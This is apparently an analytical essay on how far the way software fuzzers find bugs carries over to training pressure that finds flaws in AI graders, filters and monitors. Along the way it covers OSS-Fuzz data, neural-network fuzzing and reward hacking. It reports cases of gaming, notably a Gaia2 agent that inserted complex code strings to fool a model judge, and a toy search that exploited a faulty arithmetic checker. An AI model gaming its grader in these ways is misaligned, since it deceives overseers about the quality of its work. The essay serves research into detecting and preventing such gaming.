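# Where the analogy between fuzzing programs and optimizing against AI safeguards breaks down

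## The argument from fuzzing and four ways AI safeguards differ

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on very many generated inputs and recording the ones that make it fail. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the name to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Fuzzing has since become routine. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft all fuzz their own products, hoping to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, and the flaws they find are ones the programmers had missed.

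Some people who work on AI safety draw a wider lesson from this record. They reason that if a tool that flips bits at random finds holes in carefully written code, then the training that produces an AI system, which is itself an automated search on an enormous scale, will find the holes in the system's safeguards. Safeguards are components that developers rely on to detect, block or discourage unwanted behaviour. The result would be gaming, in which the system satisfies a safeguard or a score without delivering what the safeguard was meant to ensure. Gaming is usually called reward hacking when the score is a training reward or a test result.

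How far the record of fuzzing supports that prediction depends on how closely a safeguard under training resembles a program under a fuzzer.

### How a fuzzer searches

The most widely used fuzzers are AFL and its successor AFL++, according to Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*. Both steer by code coverage, a record of which parts of the program ran on a given input. Someone first supplies a few ordinary inputs, for instance some small valid images if the program is an image decoder. The fuzzer stores these and then repeats a short loop, which Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, give in essentially this form:

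1. The fuzzer picks an input from its store.
2. It mutates that input. AFL++ has 32 kinds of mutation, from flipping one random bit to deleting a whole block, and its main stage applies between 2 and 16 of them in a row.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input and notes which code ran and whether anything failed.
4. If the program failed, the fuzzer reports the input.
5. If the program did not fail but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to its store. Otherwise it throws the input away.

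The last of these rules accounts for most of the fuzzer's effectiveness. Suppose the image decoder runs its more complicated code only on files that begin with four particular bytes. A blind guess gets all four right with a probability of 1 in 256⁴, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte moves execution one comparison further. The fuzzer stores that input and mutates it again, so at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 trials in the right positions are enough. Manès and colleagues describe a tool, LAF-INTEL, that splits multi-byte comparisons into single-byte ones to create these partial successes.

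A fuzzer searches some program paths more than others. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a mathematical model of AFL in which the fuzzer spends most of its effort on easily reached paths. A later version, AFLFast, mutates stored inputs more often if they take rare paths, and it finds crashes faster.

Coverage guides a fuzzer's search but doesn't show whether anything has gone wrong. The fuzzer also needs a test oracle, which is a way of determining whether a given output or behaviour is a failure. The simplest oracle is the crash. When a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, the operating system usually terminates it with a fatal signal, which the fuzzer can detect without any information about the program's purpose.

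However, many memory errors do not cause a crash. Manès and colleagues give the example of an overflow that overwrites a pointer with another valid address. The program may run to the end and return a wrong result, and the fuzzer does not detect the error. Programmers therefore compile error detectors called sanitizers into the program under test. *SyzRetrospector* (2024), a study of a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, says that sanitizers "generate crashes from bugs that would normally go unnoticed". AddressSanitizer, for example, keeps a second map of memory, checks each address against the map before the program uses it, and aborts the program if the access is invalid. It slows the program by 73% on average. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) lists other sanitizers that catch reads of uninitialised memory and undefined behaviour such as integer overflow.

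A good part of fuzzing's success comes from engineering that makes silent failures detectable. This is hard for some kinds of error because no general rule separates a right output from a wrong one. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) explains that testers can then compare two programs that implement the same specification, since at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. Even when a program crashes, a person still has to check whether the crash is a bug.

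### Safeguards, graders and training

A chatbot or an AI agent is also a program, but its behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters, which are numbers that training sets and nobody writes by hand. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the system attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Training pressure is this tendency to make whatever scores well more frequent. Researchers call the resulting behaviour a policy, meaning a rule that leads from situations to actions.

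A grader can be an ordinary program, such as a suite of software tests or a checker that compares an answer with a stored solution. It can also be a trained model, such as a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to predict how good people would find an answer. In both cases, the score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designers want.

AI safeguards include graders, filters that screen requests, monitors that watch what an agent does, and a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Many of these are learned safeguards, meaning they are themselves trained models. Nobody can point to a line of code that causes their errors. The errors are statistical, and developers can retrain the models.

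### The inference and its premises

Written out, the argument from fuzzing has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Any safeguard complicated enough to be useful has flaws that its designers have not noticed.
2. A large automated search with feedback finds such flaws, as fuzzing shows.
3. Training is a large automated search with feedback, and it runs against the safeguards around the system.
4. Training makes whatever scores well more frequent, including behaviour that scores well because of a flaw.
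5. Therefore training will produce systems that game their safeguards.

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in a 2017 talk at Google, available in writing as the institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He argued that aligning AI with human purposes is hard for the same reason that computer security is hard: "systems need to be robust to intelligent searches for loopholes". A program may contain a dozen vulnerabilities that don't matter in ordinary use, but an attacker can find all twelve and chain them together.

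Soares was worried about search itself, not a hostile AI. A search through a very large space tends to end up at strange extremes, where the objective takes its highest values. The talk illustrates this with an old experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. Although nothing in the system was clever or trying to cheat, the algorithm arrived at a design that ignored the chip's capacitor and used the circuit tracks on the motherboard as a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from the test device and replayed it back to the device.

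Scott Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) illustrates the point with numbers. A single draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 only a few times in 100,000, but the largest of a great many independent draws almost certainly exceeds 4. More generally, if each of *n* independent tries hits a flaw with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 30,000, a thousand tries find the flaw about 3% of the time and a hundred thousand tries about 96% of the time. More tries help only if *p* is above zero, and the formula doesn't cover what the search does after a hit.

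The Arbital article *AI safety mindset* observes that a bridge builder needs only one design that stands up, whereas a security engineer needs a design against which every possible attack fails. Surviving every attack so far is only probabilistic evidence that a design meets this standard. The designer of a training score is in the security engineer's position, because expecting the score to lead to the intended behaviour means expecting every other available behaviour to score lower.

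Separate evidence supports the premise that flaws exist in learned safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a system fail. These systems included some that outperform any human in a narrow domain. FAR.AI concluded that this vulnerability poses serious problems for existing proposals for making AI safe.

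### What corresponds to what

A fuzzer searches over inputs to a fixed program, while training searches over policies, using a grader to score what each policy produces. If the grader corresponds to the program under test, its inputs are the policy's answers, and training can change those answers only by changing the policy. A fuzzer that finds a flaw produces one file that makes the program fail, whereas training that finds a flaw produces a disposition in the policy, which may show up again in situations that the training never included.

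Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran a small experiment in which the two kinds of search look almost alike. Ray wrote a faulty checker for arithmetic answers, which accepted the first number anywhere in a response, and a stricter one that required a marked final answer. A simple search then drew answer templates from a pool, scored them with the faulty checker, kept the high scorers, mutated them and repeated. This is the fuzzing loop with reward in place of coverage. By the last round the average reward was 0.967, but the stricter checker accepted only 15.4% of the answers. When Ray used the stricter checker to score answers, reward and measured correctness were both 0.762. These were toy tasks with deliberate faults, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common such faults are in real graders.

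Fuzzing and training also differ in the feedback they use. A fuzzer uses coverage to choose what to try next and a separate test oracle to detect failures. Training has only the reward, which comes from the component that may be flawed. When training exploits a flaw in that component, the run therefore records a success and continues, whereas a fuzzer would report a bug.

### Four differences

*Deterministic or statistical.* An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a flaw can be tied to a particular input file. Some software failures are flaky, meaning that the same input does not reliably reproduce them. This is normal with language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request now but comply with it a minute later. Learned graders also have error rates. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*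 (2026) compared language models that served as graders with the majority vote of a reference panel. The weakest, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel 76 to 82% of the time, and the strongest, GPT-OSS-120B, 92%. Such a figure is an average over answers that were not produced by a search for high scores. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, argues that it therefore overstates a grader's value in training, which requires that there be no region of wrong scores that a search can reach.

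*Fixed or retrainable.* A program does not change while a fuzzer tests it, and developers repair it afterwards by editing particular lines. But they can retrain a learned safeguard on the cases that fooled it even while the system under training continues to change. Retraining has wider and less predictable effects than editing a few lines, because it can alter how the safeguard responds to inputs that nobody had in mind. The policy also changes as it learns, producing answers unlike those on which the developers calibrated the grader.

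*Visible or silent failure.* A crash is easy to detect, but a fooled grader gives no comparable sign. Arbital mentions that the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every crash as a security flaw, however exotic, because it proves that the code can leave the bounds they set for it. Ray defines the dangerous event for a grader, a silent false positive, as an answer *c* that the grader accepts (*A*(*c*) = 1) but that is actually incorrect (*T*(*c*) = 0). The training run records *A* but has no access to *T*, so somebody must obtain a second judgement from elsewhere. *No Free Checker* recommends scoring a trained policy twice, once with the grader used in training and once with a panel of graders that the policy has never encountered. A policy that has merely learned to satisfy its own grader passes the first scoring and fails the second.

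*Aimed at flaws or elsewhere.* People build fuzzers to find flaws and judge a fuzzer by how many it finds. Developers aim training at a high score on some task, so a flaw matters to that search only if it leads to more reward. Critics of the security comparison emphasize this difference because, in their view, ordinary training contains no adversary. But the search can find a flaw without being aimed at one. Ray notes that it also doesn't need access to the grader's source code, only repeated reward. Safeguards also differ in whether they contribute to that reward. A grader does by definition, but a monitor whose verdicts never enter the reward gives the search no signal.

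### Four steps behind the word "inevitable"

The claim that "gaming is inevitable" holds for a particular flaw only if four conditions are met. The flaw must exist, and the search must reach it. The search must also keep it, so that the behaviour becomes frequent and does not drop out. Finally, nobody can have repaired the flaw in time.

*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an episode that went through three of the steps and stopped at the fourth. The researchers used the benchmark's grader as a reward for training an agent. Part of the grader was a language model acting as judge, and strings of complicated code could overwhelm it so that it accepted wrong results. On search tasks where a successful run needed only one action that wrote something, the agent began to include such strings in its attempts. These attempts earned reward, and the strings grew more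 complex as training went on. The researchers noticed the pattern and added a check on the style of the output, and this form of reward hacking did not return in later experiments.

Each of the other steps can also fail. Sometimes there is no flaw that the search can reach. In another of Ray's tests, a search that could only submit answers and see the reward fooled the faulty arithmetic checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all 100. It never fooled the stricter checker, but it drew on a fixed pool of answer templates, and a wider search might have succeeded.

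In other cases the flaw exists, but training makes little use of it. *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, which EleutherAI built to watch reward hacking emerge. Producing it through reinforcement learning was harder than the group had expected. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry a habit of exploitation from one problem to the next. Reaching a flaw once is evidently not enough. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in the attempts, and it favours an exploit over honest work only where the exploit earns more reward.

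An older dispute over repair appears in Ben Pace's essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). It quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought people would have to be rather incompetent not to provide a way to add new terms to a system's objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. Pace replied that patching after the event is sometimes good enough, but not when the flaw gives a powerful adversary a way in. If a government computer system is insecure, for example, the intruder is already inside and acting by the time anyone notices the problem. The two disagree about whether people will see a failure early enough to act on it, so the difference between visible and silent failures matters here too.

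The probabilities of the four steps multiply. If each step had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, a particular flaw would end in lasting gaming about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), which is likely but well short of inevitable. However, a complicated safeguard may have many flaws. If it had a hundred independent flaws, each with only a 5% chance of passing through all four steps, the chance that at least one would end in lasting gaming would be above 99%. These figures are illustrative rather than estimates, because real flaws are seldom independent and one repair can fix many related flaws.

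Seven cases supply most of the evidence. Each supports or weakens the inference by making some of the four steps more or less likely. The cases combine the differences in ways that make comparisons useful. For example, Google's OSS-Fuzz service and the test suites that grade coding agents both have ordinary programs as targets, so comparing them shows what changes when the search is no longer aimed at flaws.

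| Case | Kind of target | Aim of the search |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Program | Flaws |
| Fuzzing of neural networks | Learned | Flaws |
| Language model refusals | Learned | Flaws |
| Go programs facing trained adversaries | Learned | Flaws |
| Reward models | Learned | A high score |
| Test suites for coding agents | Program | A high score |
| Safety checks kept out of the reward | Mostly learned | A high score that does not depend on the check |

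## Google's OSS-Fuzz: searching fixed programs that crash visibly

Google has run the OSS-Fuzz service since 2016 to fuzz widely used open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. It covered 1,320 projects in August 2025, according to *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026). *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. The bug reports eventually become public, so researchers can measure how long the search took and check whether anyone fixed the bugs.

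A project's developers write small functions that pass the fuzzer's bytes to their code. OSS-Fuzz builds the project, by default once a day, and ClusterFuzz, Google's system for fuzzing on many machines, runs the fuzzing loop on it. When an input makes the program fail, ClusterFuzz checks whether the bug is new and trims the input to a smaller file that still triggers it. It then runs that file on older versions of the program to narrow down which change introduced the bug. The developers get a report with the file attached, and ClusterFuzz later runs the file again to check whether their fix worked. Almost every step after the first failure relies on the program failing again when it gets the same file.

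### What the fuzzers find and how quickly developers repair it

Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 bug reports from 316 projects, dated between May 2016 and October 2020. About 52% of the bugs mainly affect availability. They make the program hang, run out of memory or stop, but this alone gives an attacker no access to data. Another 23%, such as integer overflows and failed assertions, are signs of program logic that the programmers did not intend. About 14% could leak the contents of memory. Only 2% are buffer overflow writes, in which the program writes outside the memory set aside for the data, and an attacker may be able to run code.

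The mix of bugs partly reflects the test oracle, since fuzzers can report only what crashes, hangs or sets off a sanitizer. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) compared 18,794 OSS-Fuzz bugs with the same projects' publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Only 9.2% of the bugs were of a type that also appeared in their project's record. The public records include access control mistakes, for example, which Keller and colleagues could not match to any type of crash.

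In Ding and Le Goues's data, the median bug was found 5 days after it entered the code, and the median repair took another 5.3 days. Developers made 90% of their repairs within 90 days, when OSS-Fuzz publishes a bug even if it hasn't been fixed. However, 22% of all the bugs had no verified fix when Ding and Le Goues collected the reports.

The 5-day figure understates how long the search takes, because it relies on ClusterFuzz's own builds to date each bug. Keller and colleagues instead searched the projects' version histories and found the change that probably introduced each of about 8,000 bugs. The median bug was 324 days old when it was fixed, and nearly all of that time passed before detection, since developers typically responded within 2 days of it. About 47% of the traced bugs were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz.

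A fuzzer may be unable to find a bug for part of the time that the bug goes undetected. *SyzRetrospector* found that the Linux kernel's fuzzer took over 405 days on average to find a bug. The study also worked out the earliest date on which the fuzzer could have found each of 559 bugs. On average, those bugs had been in the kernel for 331 days by then, and more computing power would not have helped during that time.

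### Flaky failures mostly stay unrepaired

Ding and Le Goues classed 3,139 of the bugs they studied, or 13%, as flaky because the saved input did not reliably reproduce the failure. These bugs had much worse outcomes than the rest.

| | Flaky bugs | Other bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,139 | 20,768 |
| Median time to detection | 34 days | 4 days |
| Share without a verified fix | 86% | 12% |
| Median time to repair, if repaired | 43 days | 5.1 days |

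Determinism seems to help the defender. A developer with a file that always crashes the program can watch the crash, find the faulty lines, change them and run the file again. If the crash happens only sometimes, each step becomes guesswork. Ding and Le Goues give this explanation, and add that developers may hesitate to write a speculative patch for a fault that may not exist.

They also suggest that some flaky bugs are not faults in the software, so there is nothing to repair. For example, a program may time out because a resource was briefly unavailable. The study does not separate these cases from real faults that developers gave up on, so the gap between 86% and 12% overstates the effect of determinism by an unknown amount.

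The type of bug explains less. Timeouts (30%) and out-of-memory errors (20%) are flaky more often than other bugs, and developers may care less about them because they seldom threaten security. But developers left only 21% of the reproducible timeouts unfixed, far below 86%. ClusterFuzz also verifies a repair by running the saved input again, and when an input fails only sometimes, one clean run is weak evidence that the bug is gone. The records may therefore be wrong, in either direction, about whether some flaky bugs were repaired.

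The 13% is a low estimate because ClusterFuzz usually ignores a failure it cannot reproduce, and reports it only if it keeps occurring. The flaky bugs in the data are therefore the most frequent ones, and most of the rarer ones never reached a developer. This rule may also account for some of the 34 days to detection. The share of failures that can be reproduced varies considerably even among ordinary programs. Shirai and colleagues examined 61,444 bugs and found that the median share per project was 98.8% for Rust, between 80 and 95% for C, C++, Java and Python, and only about 50% for Go.

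The OSS-Fuzz record consists mostly of failures that can be reproduced on demand, because the service filters out most of the others. It therefore offers little evidence about how well people find and repair failures that are inherently statistical.

### Each new bug costs more than the last

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked how much more a fuzzer finds with more computing power. They ran LibFuzzer, the main fuzzer in OSS-Fuzz, for six hours on each of 263 OSS-Fuzz programs, and repeated this four times. They also ran it twenty times on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities from a Google test suite, and ran AFL for days on six other open-source programs. The experiments took more than four years of processor time in total.

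They report that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. When they plotted the number of vulnerabilities or crashes against the logarithm of the number of machines, a straight line explained between 97 and 99% of the variation. AFL's progress, measured by the number of inputs it stored, followed such a line closely on three of the six programs and grew even more slowly on the other three.

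Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the time stamps in the logs of their runs, so that eight hours on one machine stood for one hour on eight. The first regularity therefore follows from the method and is not a separate observation. The second is a finding about the fuzzer's running time, namely that the number of discoveries grows with its logarithm.

A simple model explains why. Böhme and Falk take it from *STADS* (2018), an earlier paper by Böhme that treats testing like a survey of species, in which common species turn up early and rare ones late. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a single random input triggers bug *i*. The chance that *n* inputs trigger it at least once is again 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of bugs found:

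S(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

Each term is close to 0 when *n* is much smaller than 1/*pᵢ*, about 0.63 when *n* equals 1/*pᵢ*, and close to 1 when *n* is several times 1/*pᵢ*.

Suppose that the probabilities halve from bug to bug, so that the first has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. For small probabilities (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ is very nearly e^(−*npᵢ*), so doubling the number of inputs has the same effect as doubling the probability. Each bug then has the chance of discovery that the next easier bug had before the doubling. The easiest bug was already certain to be found and still is, so the expected total rises by one. The formula gives about 10.3 expected bugs after 1,024 inputs, 11.3 after 2,048 and 20.3 after 1,048,576, so about a thousand times as many inputs roughly doubles the number of bugs. If the probabilities fell by a factor of ten from bug to bug, each new bug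 would take ten times as many inputs.

The law depends on this spread of probabilities. Böhme and Falk note that it fails if only one bug is left or if all bugs are equally hard to find. With twenty bugs, each with a one-in-a-million probability, the formula gives 12.6 expected bugs after a million inputs and 19.9 after five million. The model also assumes independent inputs and constant probabilities. Neither assumption holds for a fuzzer that learns from coverage, so the evidence for the law in that case comes from the measured curves.

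Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequences with an imaginary contest. Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs, so the company runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer for a month. With 5 million machines, twice as many as Google used, the attacker has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug. With 250 million, a hundred times as many, the attacker finds at most five.

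The 15% looks too low. It equals log 2 / log 100, the fraction of a hundredfold increase that one doubling represents on a logarithmic scale, and would be right if a hundredfold increase in machines yielded one new bug. In the example it yields five. The law then predicts that the attacker with twice the machines will find about 0.75 new bugs on average, with a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one if discoveries are independent. A defender's extensive search makes further bugs harder to find, but a rival with a somewhat larger budget could still plausibly find one.

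Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UniFuzz*, reported a result that they thought might threaten the law. They compared AFL running on as many as 128 processor cores with AFL running on a single core for the same total computing time. The parallel version covered more program paths, 1.09 times as many with 4 cores and 1.28 times as many with 128, on average over twelve programs, even though the need to exchange information between cores might be expected to make it slightly worse. This happened because AFL doubles the number of mutations for a stored input that leads to a new path. When two inputs lead to the same new path, a single core gives the extra mutations only to the first it tries, but two cores working at once can give them to both.

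This shows that Böhme and Falk were wrong to treat their estimate of the computing power required as a lower bound, but not that bugs become easy to find. "Superlinear" here means that 128 cores did somewhat better than one core given 128 times as long, and the law is about how little that longer run would add. A 28% gain in paths is small for a 128-fold increase in computing power.

A better way to reduce the computing needed is to change the probability of finding each bug. A practitioner quoted by Böhme and Falk pointed out that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, since a fuzzer that knows a file format's grammar covers more code in a fraction of the computing time. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models several ways of finding vulnerabilities. In the model, simple random mutation finds almost nothing new after a few months, but the other methods still find new vulnerabilities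 ten years later. A searcher that reasons about its target could change the probabilities much more.

### Changing code supplies new bugs

The law describes a program that stays the same, as it does during a single run, but over months developers keep changing the code. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) followed 878 OSS-Fuzz projects through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions, using over a million coverage reports. In 36% of the projects, the first session found a bug that developers later fixed. The second session did so in 20%. By the 26th session the figure had dropped below 5%, and it then settled at a median of 2.19%, declining only slightly over more than two thousand sessions.

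The law predicts the early drop, as a fuzzer works through the easy bugs, but not the later levelling-off. If the number of bugs found grew only with the logarithm of the number of sessions, the yield of each session would be roughly inversely proportional to its number, and close to zero by the thousandth session. New code probably explains why the yield stays higher. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage had changed, up or down, in 79% of the sessions that found a bug but in only 39% of those that did not. They attribute the falls in coverage to large changes in the code. Keller and colleagues' figures are also consistent with this explanation. They found that discoveries declined over time in 94.6% of projects, but in only 51.9% once they excluded bugs older than the project's use of fuzzing.

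Extra fuzzing takes many sessions to find each vulnerability, even when it concentrates on new code. Kato and colleagues trained a model to predict which days developers had introduced a vulnerability, then simulated extra fuzzing after the days it rated riskiest. The best of their five strategies needed about 92 additional sessions for each vulnerability it found.

### How far this supports the four steps

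Of the four steps, the existence of flaws is the best supported. The first session found a flaw in more than a third of the projects, even though these were important projects with experienced developers. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computation that the supply of flaws is, for practical purposes, unlimited. A run that finds nothing is weak evidence against this, because the remaining bugs may each have a low probability of being found.

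Fuzzing also supports the second step, that the search reaches flaws, but the effort required depends on how many it has to reach. For someone who wants to remove every flaw, each further bug eventually takes a multiple of the effort, while a search that needs only one flaw can stop at an easy one, unless somebody has already removed those. Gaming a safeguard may take only one flaw, so the exponential growth in effort protects a safeguard much less than it first appears to, and mainly when its developers have already searched hard for the easy flaws.

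OSS-Fuzz doesn't test the third step. A fuzzer keeps a flaw because its programmers designed it to save every input that causes a failure, so the record doesn't show whether a search with some other aim would keep a flaw it found.

The evidence on repair goes against the inference. Developers fixed 88% of the reproducible bugs, usually within days, because the search was run for their benefit and they received a file that reproduced the failure. They fixed 14% of the flaky bugs.

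## Fuzzing neural networks, where no crash marks a failure

From 2017 onwards, researchers tried methods like those of OSS-Fuzz to find flaws in neural networks, the trained models behind image recognition and chatbots. A trained image classifier normally returns the same answer for the same image, so a tester can usually reproduce a failure. The main difference from fuzzing ordinary programs is that no crash shows the tester that the network has failed.

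*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that, when given a picture of a car, returns the name of an animal and raises no error. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a classifier accepts any image of the right size, and its wrong labels look just like its right ones. Somebody therefore has to determine which outputs are wrong, which is known as the test oracle problem. A computer can easily generate millions of inputs, but labelling them all by hand is too expensive. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that with language models, people may not even agree on what a correct answer is.

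### Substitutes for the crash

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used networks to check one another. They took five datasets, including handwritten digits, driving scenes and Android apps, and tested three networks on each. For classifiers, the search starts from an input *x* that all three networks put in the same class. It then alters *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

P₁(*x*) + P₂(*x*) − λ₁P₃(*x*) + λ₂*a*(*x*)

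P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities that the three networks assign to the original class, and the program picks at random which one is network 3. *a*(*x*) is the output of a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, that no input has yet activated. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ are weights in the sum. Raising the sum pushes network 3 away from predicting the original class while the other two keep predicting it.

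An ordinary fuzzer mutates inputs at random, but DeepXplore can calculate which small change to each pixel will raise the sum, because a network's output varies smoothly with its input. On a laptop, it found an average of one disagreement per second. In one case, a driving network steered left on a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same scene.

As with two ordinary programs, a disagreement does not show which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues assume that the majority is usually right. They acknowledge that the method misses any mistake that all the networks make, but they think such mistakes are unlikely because developers mostly build networks independently. That argument is weaker when the networks learned from the same data, as all three digit classifiers did.

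*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) stays closer to the usual fuzzing loop. One of its oracles checks for "not a number", the value computers return for undefined calculations such as 0/0. Any program can detect this value, so it is the nearest thing a network has to a crash. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier using a formula they knew could produce this error. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. The fuzzer found inputs that did in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

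They also compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then altered individual test images, changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. For 70% of the images it tried, it found an altered version on which the two classifiers disagreed.

Testers can also check relations that should hold between outputs, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, paraphrasing a film review should not change whether a model classifies it as positive, and testers can check this without knowing the right answer. In *LLMORPH* (2026), Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4 and two other language models. On average 18% of the tests failed, or roughly 100,000 in total. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. The rest were false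 alarms, for example because the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Tests of ordinary programs can also raise false alarms of this kind. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for a parser of YAML, a text format often used for configuration files. Unlike a crash oracle, the test relied on the assumption that adding spaces at the end of a file never changes its content. For some blocks of text it does, so the test reported failures in a parser that was working correctly.

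### Neuron coverage is a weak guide

Code coverage, which guides ordinary fuzzers, is nearly useless for a network because every input passes through the same multiplications. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code of each network they tested but activated at most 34% of its neurons. They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. For a set of test inputs *T* and a network with neurons *N*, it is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one input:

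NC(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that an inactive neuron, like a line of code that has never run, may hide a fault. However, a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons, and *n* neurons have 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns. A few inputs can activate every neuron and still leave almost all the patterns untried. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random digit images gave nearly full coverage. They therefore used a different measure, which counts an input as new if its activations are far enough from those of every stored input.

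In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage finds more or better failures. They modified two standard adversarial attack algorithms to also reward more even activity across neurons, then used them to generate 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network, using four thresholds for each network and attack, which gave 64 correlations. Only two were strong and positive, both from the same network and attack, and 33 were negative.

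Higher coverage did not make the failures better either. Only one of 64 results strongly linked higher coverage to more natural images, and only three strongly linked it to a more even spread of predicted classes. One trial began with equal numbers of all ten digits, and after coverage was raised, 45% of the predictions were "8".

The design probably exaggerates the negative correlations, because the added term competes with the attack. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its heaviest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues also counted only successful attacks as defects, and they present the result as a lack of correlation, not as proof that coverage is useless. Still, if coverage led towards failures, the two goals should compete less. DeepXplore shows the same pattern in three comparisons on digits, where the version that optimized for coverage found about 10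 to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues argued that these disagreements were more diverse, but they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from the original image, and a more heavily altered image may simply be less realistic.

Coverage looks slightly more useful in recent work on language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on models including Llama-2, BERT and T5. They added two kinds of altered text to a test set, one that made the model fail and one that did not. The failing texts raised coverage only 0.32% more than the harmless ones, so the measures mostly reflected that the texts were new. A fuzzer guided by three measures together produced 2,045 failures per 10,000 inputs, compared with 1,604 when guided by the original form of neuron coverage alone and 1,589 with random mutation.

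This is a gain of 29% at best, whereas in TensorFuzz's numerical test the search succeeded in every run with guidance and in none without it. Guidance probably helped more there because the numerical error was rare, while wrong answers are common. If about one random edit in six already changes a model's answer, a search hardly needs guidance to find one.

### Some reported failures are not failures

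Most of these tools start from an input with a known label and assume that small changes preserve that label. Riccio and Tonella checked this assumption for five image generators with the help of 220 people. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. Automated validators, which are trained networks, accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time.

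A generated image can be valid but no longer show what the original showed. For photographs of house numbers, only 38% of the valid images, on average, still showed the original digit. Sinvad, one of the two generators that did worst, produced 100 images that the classifier had supposedly got wrong. Both assessors accepted 67 as valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so people confirmed only about six of the 100 failures. These figures don't give a general rate of false alarms, because other generators did much better on other tasks and the study used few starting classes (the digit 5 and pizza).

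A tester fuzzing a road-sign classifier might start with a photograph labelled "30 km/h", for which the classifier also returns "30 km/h". The fuzzer then darkens the image and adds a few specks of dirt, and the classifier returns "80 km/h". The fuzzer records a failure, but this could mean several things.

If people can still easily read the altered photograph as 30, the classifier has made an error. The tester can add the image to the training data with the label 30.

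But the dirt may have closed the open side of the 3, so that some people read 30 and others 80. Neither answer is then clearly wrong. A good system might report uncertainty, but a classifier that must choose a speed cannot. Training it to return 30 here would teach it to guess, and might make it misread real 80 signs.

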